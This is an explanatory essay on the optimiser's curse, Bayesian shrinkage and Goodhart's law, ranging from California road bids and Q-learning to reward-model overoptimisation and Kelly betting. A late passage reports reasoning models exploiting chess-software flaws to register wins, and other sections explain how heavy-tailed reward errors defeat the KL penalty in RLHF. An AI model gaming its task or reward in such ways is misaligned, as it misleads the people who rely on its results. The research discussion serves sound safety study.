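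Subtracting the average bias from each estimate does not replace shrinkage, and can make the choice worse. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö construct a case with 20 options. Ten have widely varying true values, with a standard deviation of 4, and their estimates are 2 units too high on average but otherwise accurate to within about 1. The other ten have true values that vary much less, and their estimates are almost unbiased but noisy, with a standard deviation of 10. Options from the noisy group are chosen too often even before any correction. Subtracting each group's average bias lowers the accurate group's estimates relative to the noisy group's, and the true value of the chosen option falls by about 0.4.

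### California's road contracts

Researchers have usually blamed the cost overruns of public projects on optimism or deliberate lowballing. To find out how much of the overrun comes from selection instead, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö studied 5,610 contracts that California's Department of Transportation (Caltrans) awarded between 2000 and 2014. Contractors submit sealed bids, and Caltrans chose the lowest in 86 per cent of cases. Because Caltrans wants a low cost, the curse here appears as winning bids that are too low. The winning bids added up to $24.88 billion and the final payments to $27.65 billion, an overrun of $2.77 billion, or 11 per cent.

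Nobody knows what the losing contractors would have cost, so Vilkkumaa and Liesiö used the 131 projects that attracted only one bid. Caltrans had no other bids to choose from on those projects, so selection can't explain any average gap between the bid and the final cost. From those projects they estimated that bids in general needed raising by 2.7 per cent. Raising every bid by that much would have removed 24 per cent of the overrun, which they call the systematic share. Shrinking each bid towards the typical cost of the job would have removed another 67 per cent, which they attribute to selection. Their model leaves the last 9 per cent unexplained.

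These shares are uncertain because they come from only 131 projects. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0 to 45 per cent for the systematic share and from 49 to 82 per cent for selection. The estimate of the systematic share may also be too low, for two reasons. First, the model treats the bidders' errors as independent, but if engineers underestimate the amount of concrete a bridge needs, the cost rises whoever builds it. Such shared errors reduce the effect of selection. Second, a contractor who expects no rivals has less reason to bid low, so the projects with one bid may understate the lowballing elsewhere. Still, selection could be ignored only if its share were much smaller than the model implies.

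The study also shows how easily researchers can miss the effect. In one simulation, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö set systematic bias to account for 44 per cent of the disappointment, but an ordinary regression on only the winners attributed all of it to bias. Flyvbjerg and Bester's record of completed projects is also limited to winners. The cause of an overrun matters for policy too. Flyvbjerg and others have proposed penalising forecasters who are repeatedly wrong, but penalties would do little about an error that arises when honest forecasts compete.

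Caltrans couldn't have used the full correction at the time, because it depends on figures known only after the work is finished. But its engineers make their own cost estimate for each job, and these turned out to predict the typical cost well. Using them as the prior would have cut the overrun from 11.1 to 2.3 per cent. Within one project the correction shrinks every bid by the same proportion on a logarithmic scale, so the lowest bidder normally stays lowest. Caltrans would therefore have hired much the same contractors and paid them much the same, but its budget would have been realistic.

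### When the winner feeds the next estimate

A road authority discovers its mistake when the bills arrive. The optimiser's curse can do more damage when an optimiser uses the highest estimate in further calculations.

Gelman considers a plan in which chance determines the situation and the decision-maker then picks the better-looking of two options. The decision-maker values the plan by averaging the winning estimates over all the situations. Each winning estimate is too high on average, so averaging them doesn't remove the bias. If the two options are always equally good and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the plan looks 0.56 units better than it is, however many situations it covers.

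Q-learning, a method that Chris Watkins introduced in 1989 for training a program by trial and error, repeats this step many times. The program keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action it receives a reward $r$, finds itself in a new situation $s'$, and moves its estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The maximum covers noisy estimates, so it is too high on average. The program then stores the result as part of another estimate, which goes into later maximums.

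Suppose every action is truly worth 0, each situation has ten actions, and each estimate keeps a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Taking the maximum once adds 0.154 on average. The long-run bias $\beta$ satisfies $\beta = \gamma(\beta + 0.154)$, so it is 1.39 when $\gamma = 0.9$, nine times the error from one maximum, and 15.2 when $\gamma = 0.99$. In a small table of estimates, the random errors disappear with enough experience, and so does the bias. Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz pointed out in 1993 that when a program has too many situations for a table and approximates the values, some error remains and the bias can persist.

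The bias affects the program's choices because it is not the same for every action. Some actions have noisier estimates than others, and the program tends to choose those. Hado van Hasselt, Arthur Guez and David Silver found in 2015 that a well-known Q-learning program for Atari video games overestimated its future scores, and that in some games its play got worse as the estimates rose sharply.

Van Hasselt had already proposed a remedy in 2010, double Q-learning. The program keeps two sets of estimates, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and learns them from different experience. To update $Q_1$, it uses $Q_1$ to pick the best-looking next action but takes that action's value from $Q_2$:

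$$r + \gamma\, Q_2\big(s',\, \arg\max_{a'} Q_1(s', a')\big)$$

An action whose estimate in $Q_1$ is high by chance is no more likely to have a high estimate by chance in $Q_2$, so the upward bias disappears. A smaller downward bias can replace it. If three options are worth −1, 0 and 1 and the estimates have noise of 1, the option that $Q_1$ picks is worth about 0.68 on average. Its $Q_2$ estimate therefore also averages about 0.68, which is less than the best option's value of 1.

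Later methods deliberately erred on the low side. In 2018 Scott Fujimoto, Herke van Hoof and David Meger had their program use the lower of two estimates, a practice that became common in programs that learn to control robots. Training for language models mostly relies on methods that don't take a maximum over estimated action values, so this loop doesn't arise there. But developers still test variants and keep the winner. *SAGE* (2026) describes AI agents that rewrite a prompt, the written instructions for a language model, over eight rounds of testing. Multiplying the measured gains of the winning versions gave an improvement of 29.4 per cent, which *SAGE* calls optimistically biased. Across all 19 versions tested, including the losers, the true gains appeared to average 1.02 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.88, and the noise in the tests was larger than that. On those figures, if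 a version seemed to gain 5 per cent, with a standard error of 2.5, the best estimate of its true gain would be about 2.5 per cent.

### Learning the prior from past cases

*SAGE* took its prior from the tests themselves, an approach statisticians call empirical Bayes. If noise is independent of true value, the variance of the estimates is the variance of the true values plus the variance of the noise. Suppose past estimates have a standard deviation of 1.5 and repeated measurement shows that the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The true values then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2.25 - 1}$, or about 1.1, even though nobody has observed a true value directly. The calculation has to include losing projects, since a record of winners alone would make the typical project look too good.

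Nineteen tests are few for this purpose, but large internet companies run thousands. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the method on 167 online experiments that Meta had later repeated with new participants. Shrinking all the original estimates according to one prior reduced their average distance from the repeat results by 12 per cent, compared with taking them at face value. A more flexible version reduced it by 21 per cent. The repeats were noisy too, so no method could have brought the gap to zero. Meta's researchers were testing their own invention, but a comparison with fresh data is much stronger evidence than a simulation.

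The flexible version did better because a few changes to Meta's products had unusually large effects, and uniform shrinkage reduced those estimates too much. In simulations where the true effects were very heavy-tailed but the prior was normal, uniform shrinkage was less accurate than no correction. Mudd and colleagues therefore let the prior variance grow with the estimate. If the usual prior variance and the noise variance are both 1, uniform shrinkage halves every estimate, whereas their method reduces an estimate of 1 to 0.33 but an estimate of 10 only to 9.6.

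That is sensible if extreme results usually reflect extreme effects. If they usually reflect a fault in the data, it is the wrong way round, and an estimate of 10 deserves more suspicion than an estimate of 1. So the optimiser needs to know which has the heavier tail, the true values or the errors. Meta could find out by repeating experiments. (No amount of repetition would reveal that Meta was measuring the wrong thing, which is the subject of Goodhart's law.)

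Mudd and colleagues also explain when a Bayesian can ignore selection. If a company tests many different changes and launches the ones with good results, the posterior mean for each launched change needs no further adjustment. But if it tests one change many times and keeps only the tests that came out well, the usual formula gives the wrong answer. The same problem arises when a consultant reports only his busiest day of traffic, and the remedy is to include the missing days in the evidence.

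All this relies on past cases being comparable with the present one. *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025) notes that the standard formula treats all experiments as draws from one common distribution, which is often false. A company that tests button colours for years and then redesigns its whole site can't learn much about the redesign from the button tests. *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (Zhang, 2026) studies how borrowing from such loosely related experiments can introduce its own bias. One of Zhang's proposals is to test for that bias first and use the old experiments only if it appears low.

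### When the prior is a guess

Some decisions have no past cases on which to base a prior. The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, applied the optimiser's curse to rankings of threats to humanity's survival, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. Humanity has never gone extinct, so titotal had to choose the prior by judgement.

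In the simulation, a researcher examines 100 threats. Their true probabilities of causing extinction follow a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution. None is below one in ten million, and the share of threats above any given probability falls tenfold each time that probability rises tenfold. The researcher's estimate for each threat is the true probability multiplied by a random factor that lies between 1/100 and 100 about 68 per cent of the time. Estimates above 100 per cent count as 100 per cent. The researcher then picks the threat with the highest estimate.

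In the median run that estimate was about 60,000 times too high. In one run the top threat had an estimated probability of 6.64 per cent and a true probability of 0.00002 per cent. The median overestimate was around 1,000 times with ten threats and around a million times with 1,000 threats. Reducing the typical error from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10 cut the overestimate roughly a hundredfold.

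titotal is open about how weak the foundations are. The argument for a power law is that the sizes of earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks roughly follow one, but those are comparisons within one kind of threat and the model needs a comparison between kinds. The size of the errors comes from the disagreement among forecasters, who may all be wrong together. The model also leaves out correlations between threats, which would probably make the curse milder. titotal adds that a danger can deserve attention even if it is very unlikely to kill everyone.

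Commenters on titotal's post questioned the model's assumptions. dan.pandori argued that the true risks varied too little and the errors too much, and that this fully explained the result. titotal responded with a run that had more widely spread true risks and smaller errors, and the median overestimate was still more than 100-fold. Jack_S objected that the model practically rules out high-probability threats from the start and doesn't account for learning from evidence. He added that many people had come to worry about AI independently, often before anyone ranked it against other dangers.

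The objection about high-probability threats is strong. Under titotal's original prior, each threat has a one in 100,000 chance of having a true probability above 1 per cent, so the chance that any of the 100 does is about 0.1 per cent. Anyone who accepts that prior should think an estimate of 1 per cent is almost certainly wrong, whether or not it is the highest on a list. If the exponent of the power law falls from 2 to 1.5, as in titotal's second run, and the minimum stays the same, the chance that at least one threat exceeds 1 per cent rises to 27 per cent. Nobody has the data needed to distinguish between these two priors.

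An expected-value maximiser also needs the mean of its posterior, not the median given in the headline. Under all of titotal's original assumptions, an estimate of 1 per cent leads to a posterior median of about one in three million. But the mean is about one in 85,000, because the small chance that the threat is real contributes most of the average. The maximiser should therefore divide the estimate by about 850, which is still a large correction but far smaller than the median suggests.

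The commenter MaxReith observed that when all the estimates are equally noisy, the threat with the highest estimate is still the best one to pick, even if that estimate is too high. That changes if some threats are better understood than others. titotal ran a version with 50 "grounded" threats, whose estimates were typically within a factor of 10 of the true value, and 50 "speculative" ones, whose estimates were typically within a factor of 100. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but the grounded one was actually four times as dangerous as the speculative one.

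This result depends on giving both groups the same prior, and Jim Buhler questioned whether that is justified. Someone who compares health programmes in poor countries knows roughly how effective such programmes are, so they should adjust a surprising estimate for a new one towards the average. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has used priors in this way against claims of enormous benefit. Buhler doubted that the average health programme is any guide to the effectiveness of a project to prevent extinction.

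The same doubt applies to the speculative project with an estimate of 1.5. It ranked below the well-studied one because the prior variance was 1 for both. If speculative projects really vary more, with a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the estimate shrinks only to 1.04 and the speculative project ranks higher. An authority can check which figure is right if it has records of 500 similar projects. Without records it has to guess, and which project it builds depends on that guess.

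## What happens when the optimiser maximises the wrong value function

Records of 500 similar projects show how far to shrink an estimate, but only if they measure what the authority cares about. Suppose the authority ranks road projects by the travel time they save and leaves out crashes. Project A saves 10 units of time but does 4 units of harm through extra crashes, while project B saves 9 units and does no harm. With one traffic survey, the authority might rank either project first. After a thousand surveys, it knows that A saves more time, so it builds A, with a true value of 6, and rejects B, with a true value of 9. It would do better on average with one survey, because it would sometimes choose B.

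Further surveys average out random errors but don't correct this misspecification, because every survey of project A leaves out the crashes. A longer list of projects makes the omission more harmful, because it will contain more roads that save time by being dangerous, and those will rank near the top.

### Goodhart's law

Travel time is a proxy here, a measurable quantity that the optimiser maximises in place of true value. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. This observation, now called Goodhart's law, is better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

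In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) defines in a line each:

- Regressional Goodhart comes from an imperfect correlation between proxy and goal. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. The tallest candidates will usually be good, but not as good as their height suggests.
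- Extremal Goodhart occurs when the relationship between proxy and goal changes at extreme values. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal Goodhart occurs when proxy and goal go together but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, mention the length of answers. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative.
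- Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone games the proxy. A promoter who knows that an authority funds projects with high benefit-cost ratios can submit a low cost forecast.

Demski and Garrabrant think regressional Goodhart is the easiest to beat, because Bayesian shrinkage corrects it. They consider extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate. A coach's records contain many players between 1.8 and 2.1 metres tall and none of Wadlow's height, so they don't show where extra height stops helping.

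### Why the tail of the error matters

Whether it helps to search hard for high proxy scores depends largely on how often the proxy's errors are very large. Let the proxy score be $U = \mu + X$, where $\mu$ is an option's true value and $X$ is an error independent of it. If both are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, an option's expected true value is half its score, so harder optimisation still helps. An option that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2, and one that scores 20 has an expected true value of 10.

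The error could instead have a heavy tail with the same variance of 1. One example is a density proportional to $1/(1+x^2)^2$, a rescaled Student's t distribution. An option could score 20 with a true value of 10 and an error of 10, but a true value of 10 is about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times less likely than one near 0. An error of 20 is only about 160,000 times less likely than one near 0, so almost every option that scores 20 has an ordinary true value and a very large error.

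| Proxy score | Expected true value with a normal error | Expected true value with a heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.20 |

With the heavy-tailed error, an option with a large score $u$ has an expected true value of roughly $4/u$. An option with true value $\mu$ needs an error of $u - \mu$ to reach that score, and the probability density of that error is about $1 + 4\mu/u$ times the density at $u$. Averaging $\mu$ with these weights gives $4/u$, because $\mu$ has mean 0 and variance 1. So as the score rises, the expected true value falls towards 0, the average of all options, and a very thorough search does barely better than a random choice.

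A trial on ordinary options could easily miss the problem, because the proxy's correlation with true value is 0.71 in both cases. An optimiser that treats the proxy as its value function picks an option that scores 20 on the proxy over one that scores 3. An authority that knew the distribution of the error could rank options by posterior mean instead, and would then prefer the option that scores 3.

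El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove results of this kind for several distributions. They too assume that the proxy is the true value plus an independent error. They then calculate the correlation between proxy score and true value among options that score above a cutoff. As the cutoff rises, this correlation falls to zero in the weak form of Goodhart's law, so further optimisation is useless, and becomes negative in the strong form, so further optimisation does harm.

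| True value | Error | Among the highest scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Correlation reaches zero and true value stops rising |
| Normal | Normal | Correlation shrinks very slowly and true value keeps rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | True value rises, then falls back to the average |
| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | Correlation becomes negative |
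| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Correlation approaches 1 |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for cases where the true value is uniformly distributed and the error follows a power law. If the correlation between estimated and true value across all options is $\rho$, harm can begin once the optimiser selects a fraction of the options smaller than $\sqrt{1/\rho^2 - 1}$. With a correlation of 0.9, it should select no less than about the top half. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

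These figures are alarming, but they assume the true value can't exceed 1. In a case where the true value also followed a power law, and the error's standard deviation was 1/256 of the true value's, the harm started only at around the best one in 4 million options.

### A penalty that heavy tails defeat

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied a common safeguard in AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a language model's answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the language model to score highly with the reward model. Because the reward model makes mistakes, the developers also subtract a penalty for moving away from the original language model's behaviour. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

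$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where $Q(x)$ is the original model's probability of giving answer $x$ and $P(x)$ is the trained model's.

Suppose the original model's chance of scoring above $t$ is $1/t^3$, which is a heavy tail. Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in 100 adds about 15 to the average score, with a divergence of only 0.15. Raising the chance of a score above a million to one in 100,000 adds the same 15, with a divergence of 0.0003. If scores were normally distributed, a one in 100 chance of a score above 1,000 would mean a divergence of about 5,000. So with a heavy tail, the trained model can get a huge proxy reward with almost no penalty. If the true value has a light tail, practically all of that reward is error.

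Kwa and colleagues prove that such behaviours exist whenever the scores are heavy-tailed, although training won't necessarily find them. They also prove that expected true value grows without limit as developers relax the penalty, provided that error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit.

They examined two openly available reward models to find out which case applies. The first model's scores for random strings of text were roughly normally distributed. The second model's scores were roughly normally distributed for 16,000 answers from a language model, but ambiguous for 30,000 random strings. Light-tailed scores suggest a light-tailed error but don't prove it, and both reward models were small even by 2024 standards.

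Light tails also aren't enough if the error depends on the true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values are normal with variance 1, and the proxy is exact except for options worth between −1 and 1. For those, the error is normal with variance 4. The error averages zero at every true value, and its tail is light. Yet a score of 20 is far more likely to come from a mediocre option with a large error than from an option truly worth 20. However high the optimiser sets its threshold, the options it selects are worth no more than 1 on average. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it should be 1, since the mediocre options worth nearly 1 need the smallest errors to pass a high threshold.)

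El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the error again averages zero and has the same small variance at every true value, but has a thicker tail for worse options. The highest scores then come from ever worse options, and the expected true value falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi have since developed a version of the theory that does not assume independence, in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025).

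### Leaving something out

When a value function omits something people care about, its error naturally depends on the true value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes. People want more of every attribute, but there is a limit on how much of them the world can hold at once. A machine maximises a proxy that covers only some of the attributes.

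In their example, a website ranks its content, and its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four attributes can total at most 100. Suppose the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue or engagement, and the designer tells the machine to maximise revenue plus engagement.

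| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. True value also rises at first, because the site had neglected revenue and engagement, but it ends lower than it began. A designer who checked midway would have concluded that the proxy worked very well.

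The optimiser reduces diversity and well-being because they compete with revenue and engagement for the same attention. If they used none of it, reducing them would not increase revenue or engagement.

The loss in the table stops when the omitted attributes reach zero, but in other cases it has no limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a machine that keeps maximising an incomplete proxy will eventually push true value below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. The first is that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable, which happens when people get less and less from each extra unit of an attribute. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to cause such a loss. Water quality in a river meets the second condition if people downstream depend on it to live, but the colour of the road signs probably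 doesn't.

### Small errors in a complete value function

A value function might cover everything that matters and still get something slightly wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2009 that human value is fragile, so a world optimised for a slightly altered version of it could be worthless. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines this idea in three mathematical settings. In each, researchers test how closely a machine's value function matches the human one, and a machine that passes then optimises with unlimited power.

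In the simplest case, there are finitely many states, and the test limits the share of states on which the two value functions disagree. Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction where a machine controls two switches. People assign a value of 0.9 to sending both trains straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 to making only one turn, and 0 to making both turn, because the trains would crash. A machine could assign the same values to the first three states but give the crash a value of 1. It would then choose the crash, even though it is wrong about only one state. With 20 switches there are over a million states, and an error about one of them could still cause a crash.

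The danger shrinks if people would be perfectly happy with many of the states. If $k$ states have the highest possible value, a proxy is certain to lead to the worst state only if it assigns wrong values to at least $k + 1$ states, because it must undervalue all $k$ of the best states and overvalue the worst one.

In the second setting, the states form a continuum, and the test limits how often the two functions differ by more than a small tolerance. However strict the test is, some function passes it and still leads the optimiser to the worst state. Cross and colleagues construct one by adding a spike to the human value function at its lowest point. The spike is so thin that the test almost never samples it, but an optimiser with unlimited power will find it.

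Both results depend on limiting how often the proxy is wrong without limiting how wrong it is. Suppose instead that the proxy is never off by more than $\varepsilon$ for any option. If $A^*$ is the option with the highest proxy score and $B$ is the truly best option, then

$$\mu_{A^*} \;\geq\; U_{A^*} - \varepsilon \;\geq\; U_B - \varepsilon \;\geq\; \mu_B - 2\varepsilon$$

so the optimiser loses at most $2\varepsilon$, however powerful it is. Small errors are harmless if they are small everywhere. The trouble is that nobody can establish this by testing a sample of options, unless they also know that neither function changes too steeply between the options they test. A spike is precisely a place where the proxy changes very steeply.

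In the third setting, the machine's value function includes all the right attributes but may trade them off differently than people would. This gives a better guarantee, because the machine will at least reach a state in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. But people may hate some of those states. For example, a restaurant's machine whose value function includes the number of meals and customer satisfaction could serve as many terrible meals as possible.

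The loss from maximising the wrong value function depends on the shape of the feasible set. Suppose the true value is $2a + b$ and the proxy is $a + 2b$. If $a$ and $b$ share a budget of 10, the optimiser spends it all on $b$ and gets a true value of 10 out of a possible 20. If the limit is instead $a^2 + b^2 \leq 100$, each extra unit of $b$ requires giving up more $a$ than the last, so the optimiser chooses a mixture with a true value of 17.9 out of a possible 22.4. The error in the value function is the same in both cases, but the loss falls from half of the possible value to a fifth.

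Cross and colleagues prove that ruinous proxies can pass these tests, but acknowledge that they don't prove training is likely to produce them. They describe the function with the spike as "not particularly natural". Their model doesn't include a probability distribution over the value functions that training might produce, so they can't say how likely this one is.

### Rise and fall in simulated worlds

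*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measured how often an optimiser does harm by pushing a proxy too far. It used Markov decision processes, which are simple simulated worlds where an agent collects rewards and its actions affect which state it moves to next. The worlds included grids, grids with a cliff, branching trees and random networks of up to 512 states.

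For each world, the researchers drew two reward functions at random. They treated one as the true reward and made a series of proxies by blending it with the other in different proportions. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure and recorded the true reward. In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases, the true reward ended below an earlier peak.

That percentage is weak evidence about proxies in general, because engineers don't choose reward functions by blending random ones. But the rewards in these worlds are bounded, so a heavy tail can't be the cause.

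Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop with geometry. They represent each way of behaving as a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each state. The points for all possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces. Each reward function corresponds to a direction, and the reward increases as the point moves that way. The optimiser starts with a point inside the solid and moves it in the proxy's direction. This also raises the true reward if the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees. When the point reaches a face, it cannot go further that way and has to slide along the face. Sliding still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward, and the risk is greater when the angle is large.

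El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a different cause, an optimiser that changes the people it serves. Users of their recommendation system grow to like whatever it has already shown them. The developers' test measures the users' own tastes correctly but gives them ten times their real weight. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with users' real satisfaction. The algorithm that did best on the test scored 61,099 there but only 986 on real satisfaction, when 56,539 was possible. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that picking the algorithm with the highest test score can leave users badly served even when the test correlates well with their satisfaction.

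### Rise and fall in language models

In 2022, Gao and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this problem in language models. Collecting new human ratings at every stage of training would have been expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained proxy reward models on its labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies. As a language model moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose and later fell. It fell less when the proxy was larger or had more training data.

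For reinforcement learning, the curve they found was

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold score, $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The gain is largest at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$. So whatever the constants are, the whole gain has gone by the time the divergence is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times what it was at the peak.

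Kwa and colleagues later found light-tailed scores in open reward models, which makes this decline puzzling, because light-tailed errors that are independent of true value shouldn't cause one. They suspect that the errors weren't independent, and that answers the reward model greatly overrated also tended to have features people dislike. But they can't rule out that Gao and colleagues' reward models had heavier tails than the open ones they measured.

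In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. They used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length didn't remove the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026) still treats the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues as its closest empirical predecessor, and notes that they varied the amount of preference data without finding an explicit law for its effect.

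Gao and colleagues warned against extrapolating from their curves because their language models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy, but more recent models are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes a 2025 experiment in which Bondarenko and colleagues told reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to win against a chess engine. When the engine was too strong for them, the models often exploited flaws in the chess software to register a win. The experiment doesn't measure how true value changes with optimisation pressure, so it can't confirm or correct the 2022 curve. But it shows a failure that the curve wouldn't have predicted, because a program that finds such a flaw can go from playing chess to cheating in one step.

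### When optimising a proxy still helps

Proxies often work well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has made language models more useful even though every reward model has errors. In about four-fifths of Karwowski and colleagues' cases, the true reward never fell below an earlier peak.

One reason is that most searches cover few options. In the example with the heavy-tailed error, the highest score among ten options is typically about 2, and an option with that score has an expected true value of about 1.2. Among a million options, the highest score is typically 60 or more, and the expected true value of that option is below 0.1. An authority choosing among ten proposed routes can therefore do well with a proxy that would give poor results in a computer search through a million designs.

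A longer search is also worthwhile if true values have a heavier tail than the errors in estimating them, which Maier and colleagues call the benign case. This is plausible for investments, where a few return a hundred times their cost, as long as the accounts are reliable.

Attributes omitted from the proxy do no damage if the optimiser can't change them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that when a machine holds every omitted attribute constant, and its proxy values the remaining attributes correctly, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value. For example, a road authority that may only rebuild existing roads won't fell a forest that its proxy omits. But someone has to know which attributes to protect, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is difficult to make a machine avoid affecting a large and unknown set of them. They also show that small improvements in an incomplete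 proxy improve true value if the proxy covers the attributes that currently matter most and the machine doesn't waste resources. People then have to revise the proxy before different attributes matter most.

The optimiser can also stop early. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. In their experiments, the rule prevented every drop in true reward, but it also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type of world. This is because it stops as soon as reward might start to fall under any reward function within the limit. If the assumed limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

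Maier and colleagues doubt that anyone can set such a limit for general-purpose AI. Developers can't express what people want mathematically, so they can't calculate the tail of the error or locate the breaking point in advance. Maier and colleagues conclude that the strong form of Goodhart's law is a plausible default and that developers should cap optimisation.

They are probably right that nobody can calculate the breaking point, but that doesn't mean the error has a heavy tail. Their main evidence for a heavy tail is that a proxy for human preferences leaves many things unconstrained, so the error can grow in many directions. That is a reasonable worry, but they offer no measurements to support it. People who can't define true value can often still recognise it, and may notice when it stops rising. For example, a road authority can count the crashes on its first ten roads before it builds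 the next hundred. This works only if the authority can tolerate the mistakes it makes on the first ten.

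## Rare, enormous and irreversible outcomes

An authority that builds ten disappointing roads still has most of its budget and has learned something, but a gambler who loses everything on one bet has nothing left to stake on the next.

Suppose a gambler has a 60 per cent chance of winning each bet, which doubles his stake if he wins and loses it if he doesn't. If every unit of money is worth the same to him, he should stake everything on every bet, because each unit he stakes returns 1.2 on average. Ten such bets multiply his expected wealth by $1.2^{10}$, or about 6.2. But his chance of winning all ten is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6 per cent. He ends up with 1,024 times his starting money if he does, and nothing if he loses even once.

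If 0.6 is the right figure, he knowingly accepts a 99.4 per cent chance of ruin. The rule can recommend options that will predictably lose, and the essay *Expected Utility Maximization* defends this feature. A critic can say that his value function is wrong, but not that he has miscalculated.

If he still believes his chance of winning each bet is 0.6 but it is really 0.5, the same ten bets have an expected gain of zero and leave him a 0.1 per cent chance of avoiding ruin. This time he takes the risk by mistake. If the true chance is 0.45, his expected loss is 65 per cent of his wealth. He can't tell these cases apart when he bets, and he will almost certainly be out of money before he has enough results to do so.

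### How an overestimated edge leads to overbetting

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out which stake makes wealth grow fastest over a long series of bets. If a gambler stakes a fraction $f$ of his wealth at even money and wins with probability $p$, the logarithm of his wealth grows on average by

$$g(f) = p\log(1+f) + (1-p)\log(1-f)$$

per bet. This is highest at $f = 2p - 1$. With $p = 0.6$ he should stake 20 per cent, and his wealth then grows by about 2 per cent a bet. After 100 bets the median gambler has 7.5 times his starting wealth. Kelly's gambler still maximises an expected value, but with Bernoulli's kind of caution, because his value function is the logarithm of wealth.

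This caution doesn't protect him from a bad estimate. If the true chance is 0.5, a 20 per cent stake shrinks his wealth by about 2 per cent a bet, and after 100 bets the median gambler has 13 per cent of his starting wealth left.

| Estimated chance | True chance | Stake | Growth per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 20% | +2.0% |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 20% | 0.0% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 20% | −2.0% |
| 0.55 | 0.6 | 10% | +1.5% |
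| 0.55 | 0.55 | 10% | +0.5% |

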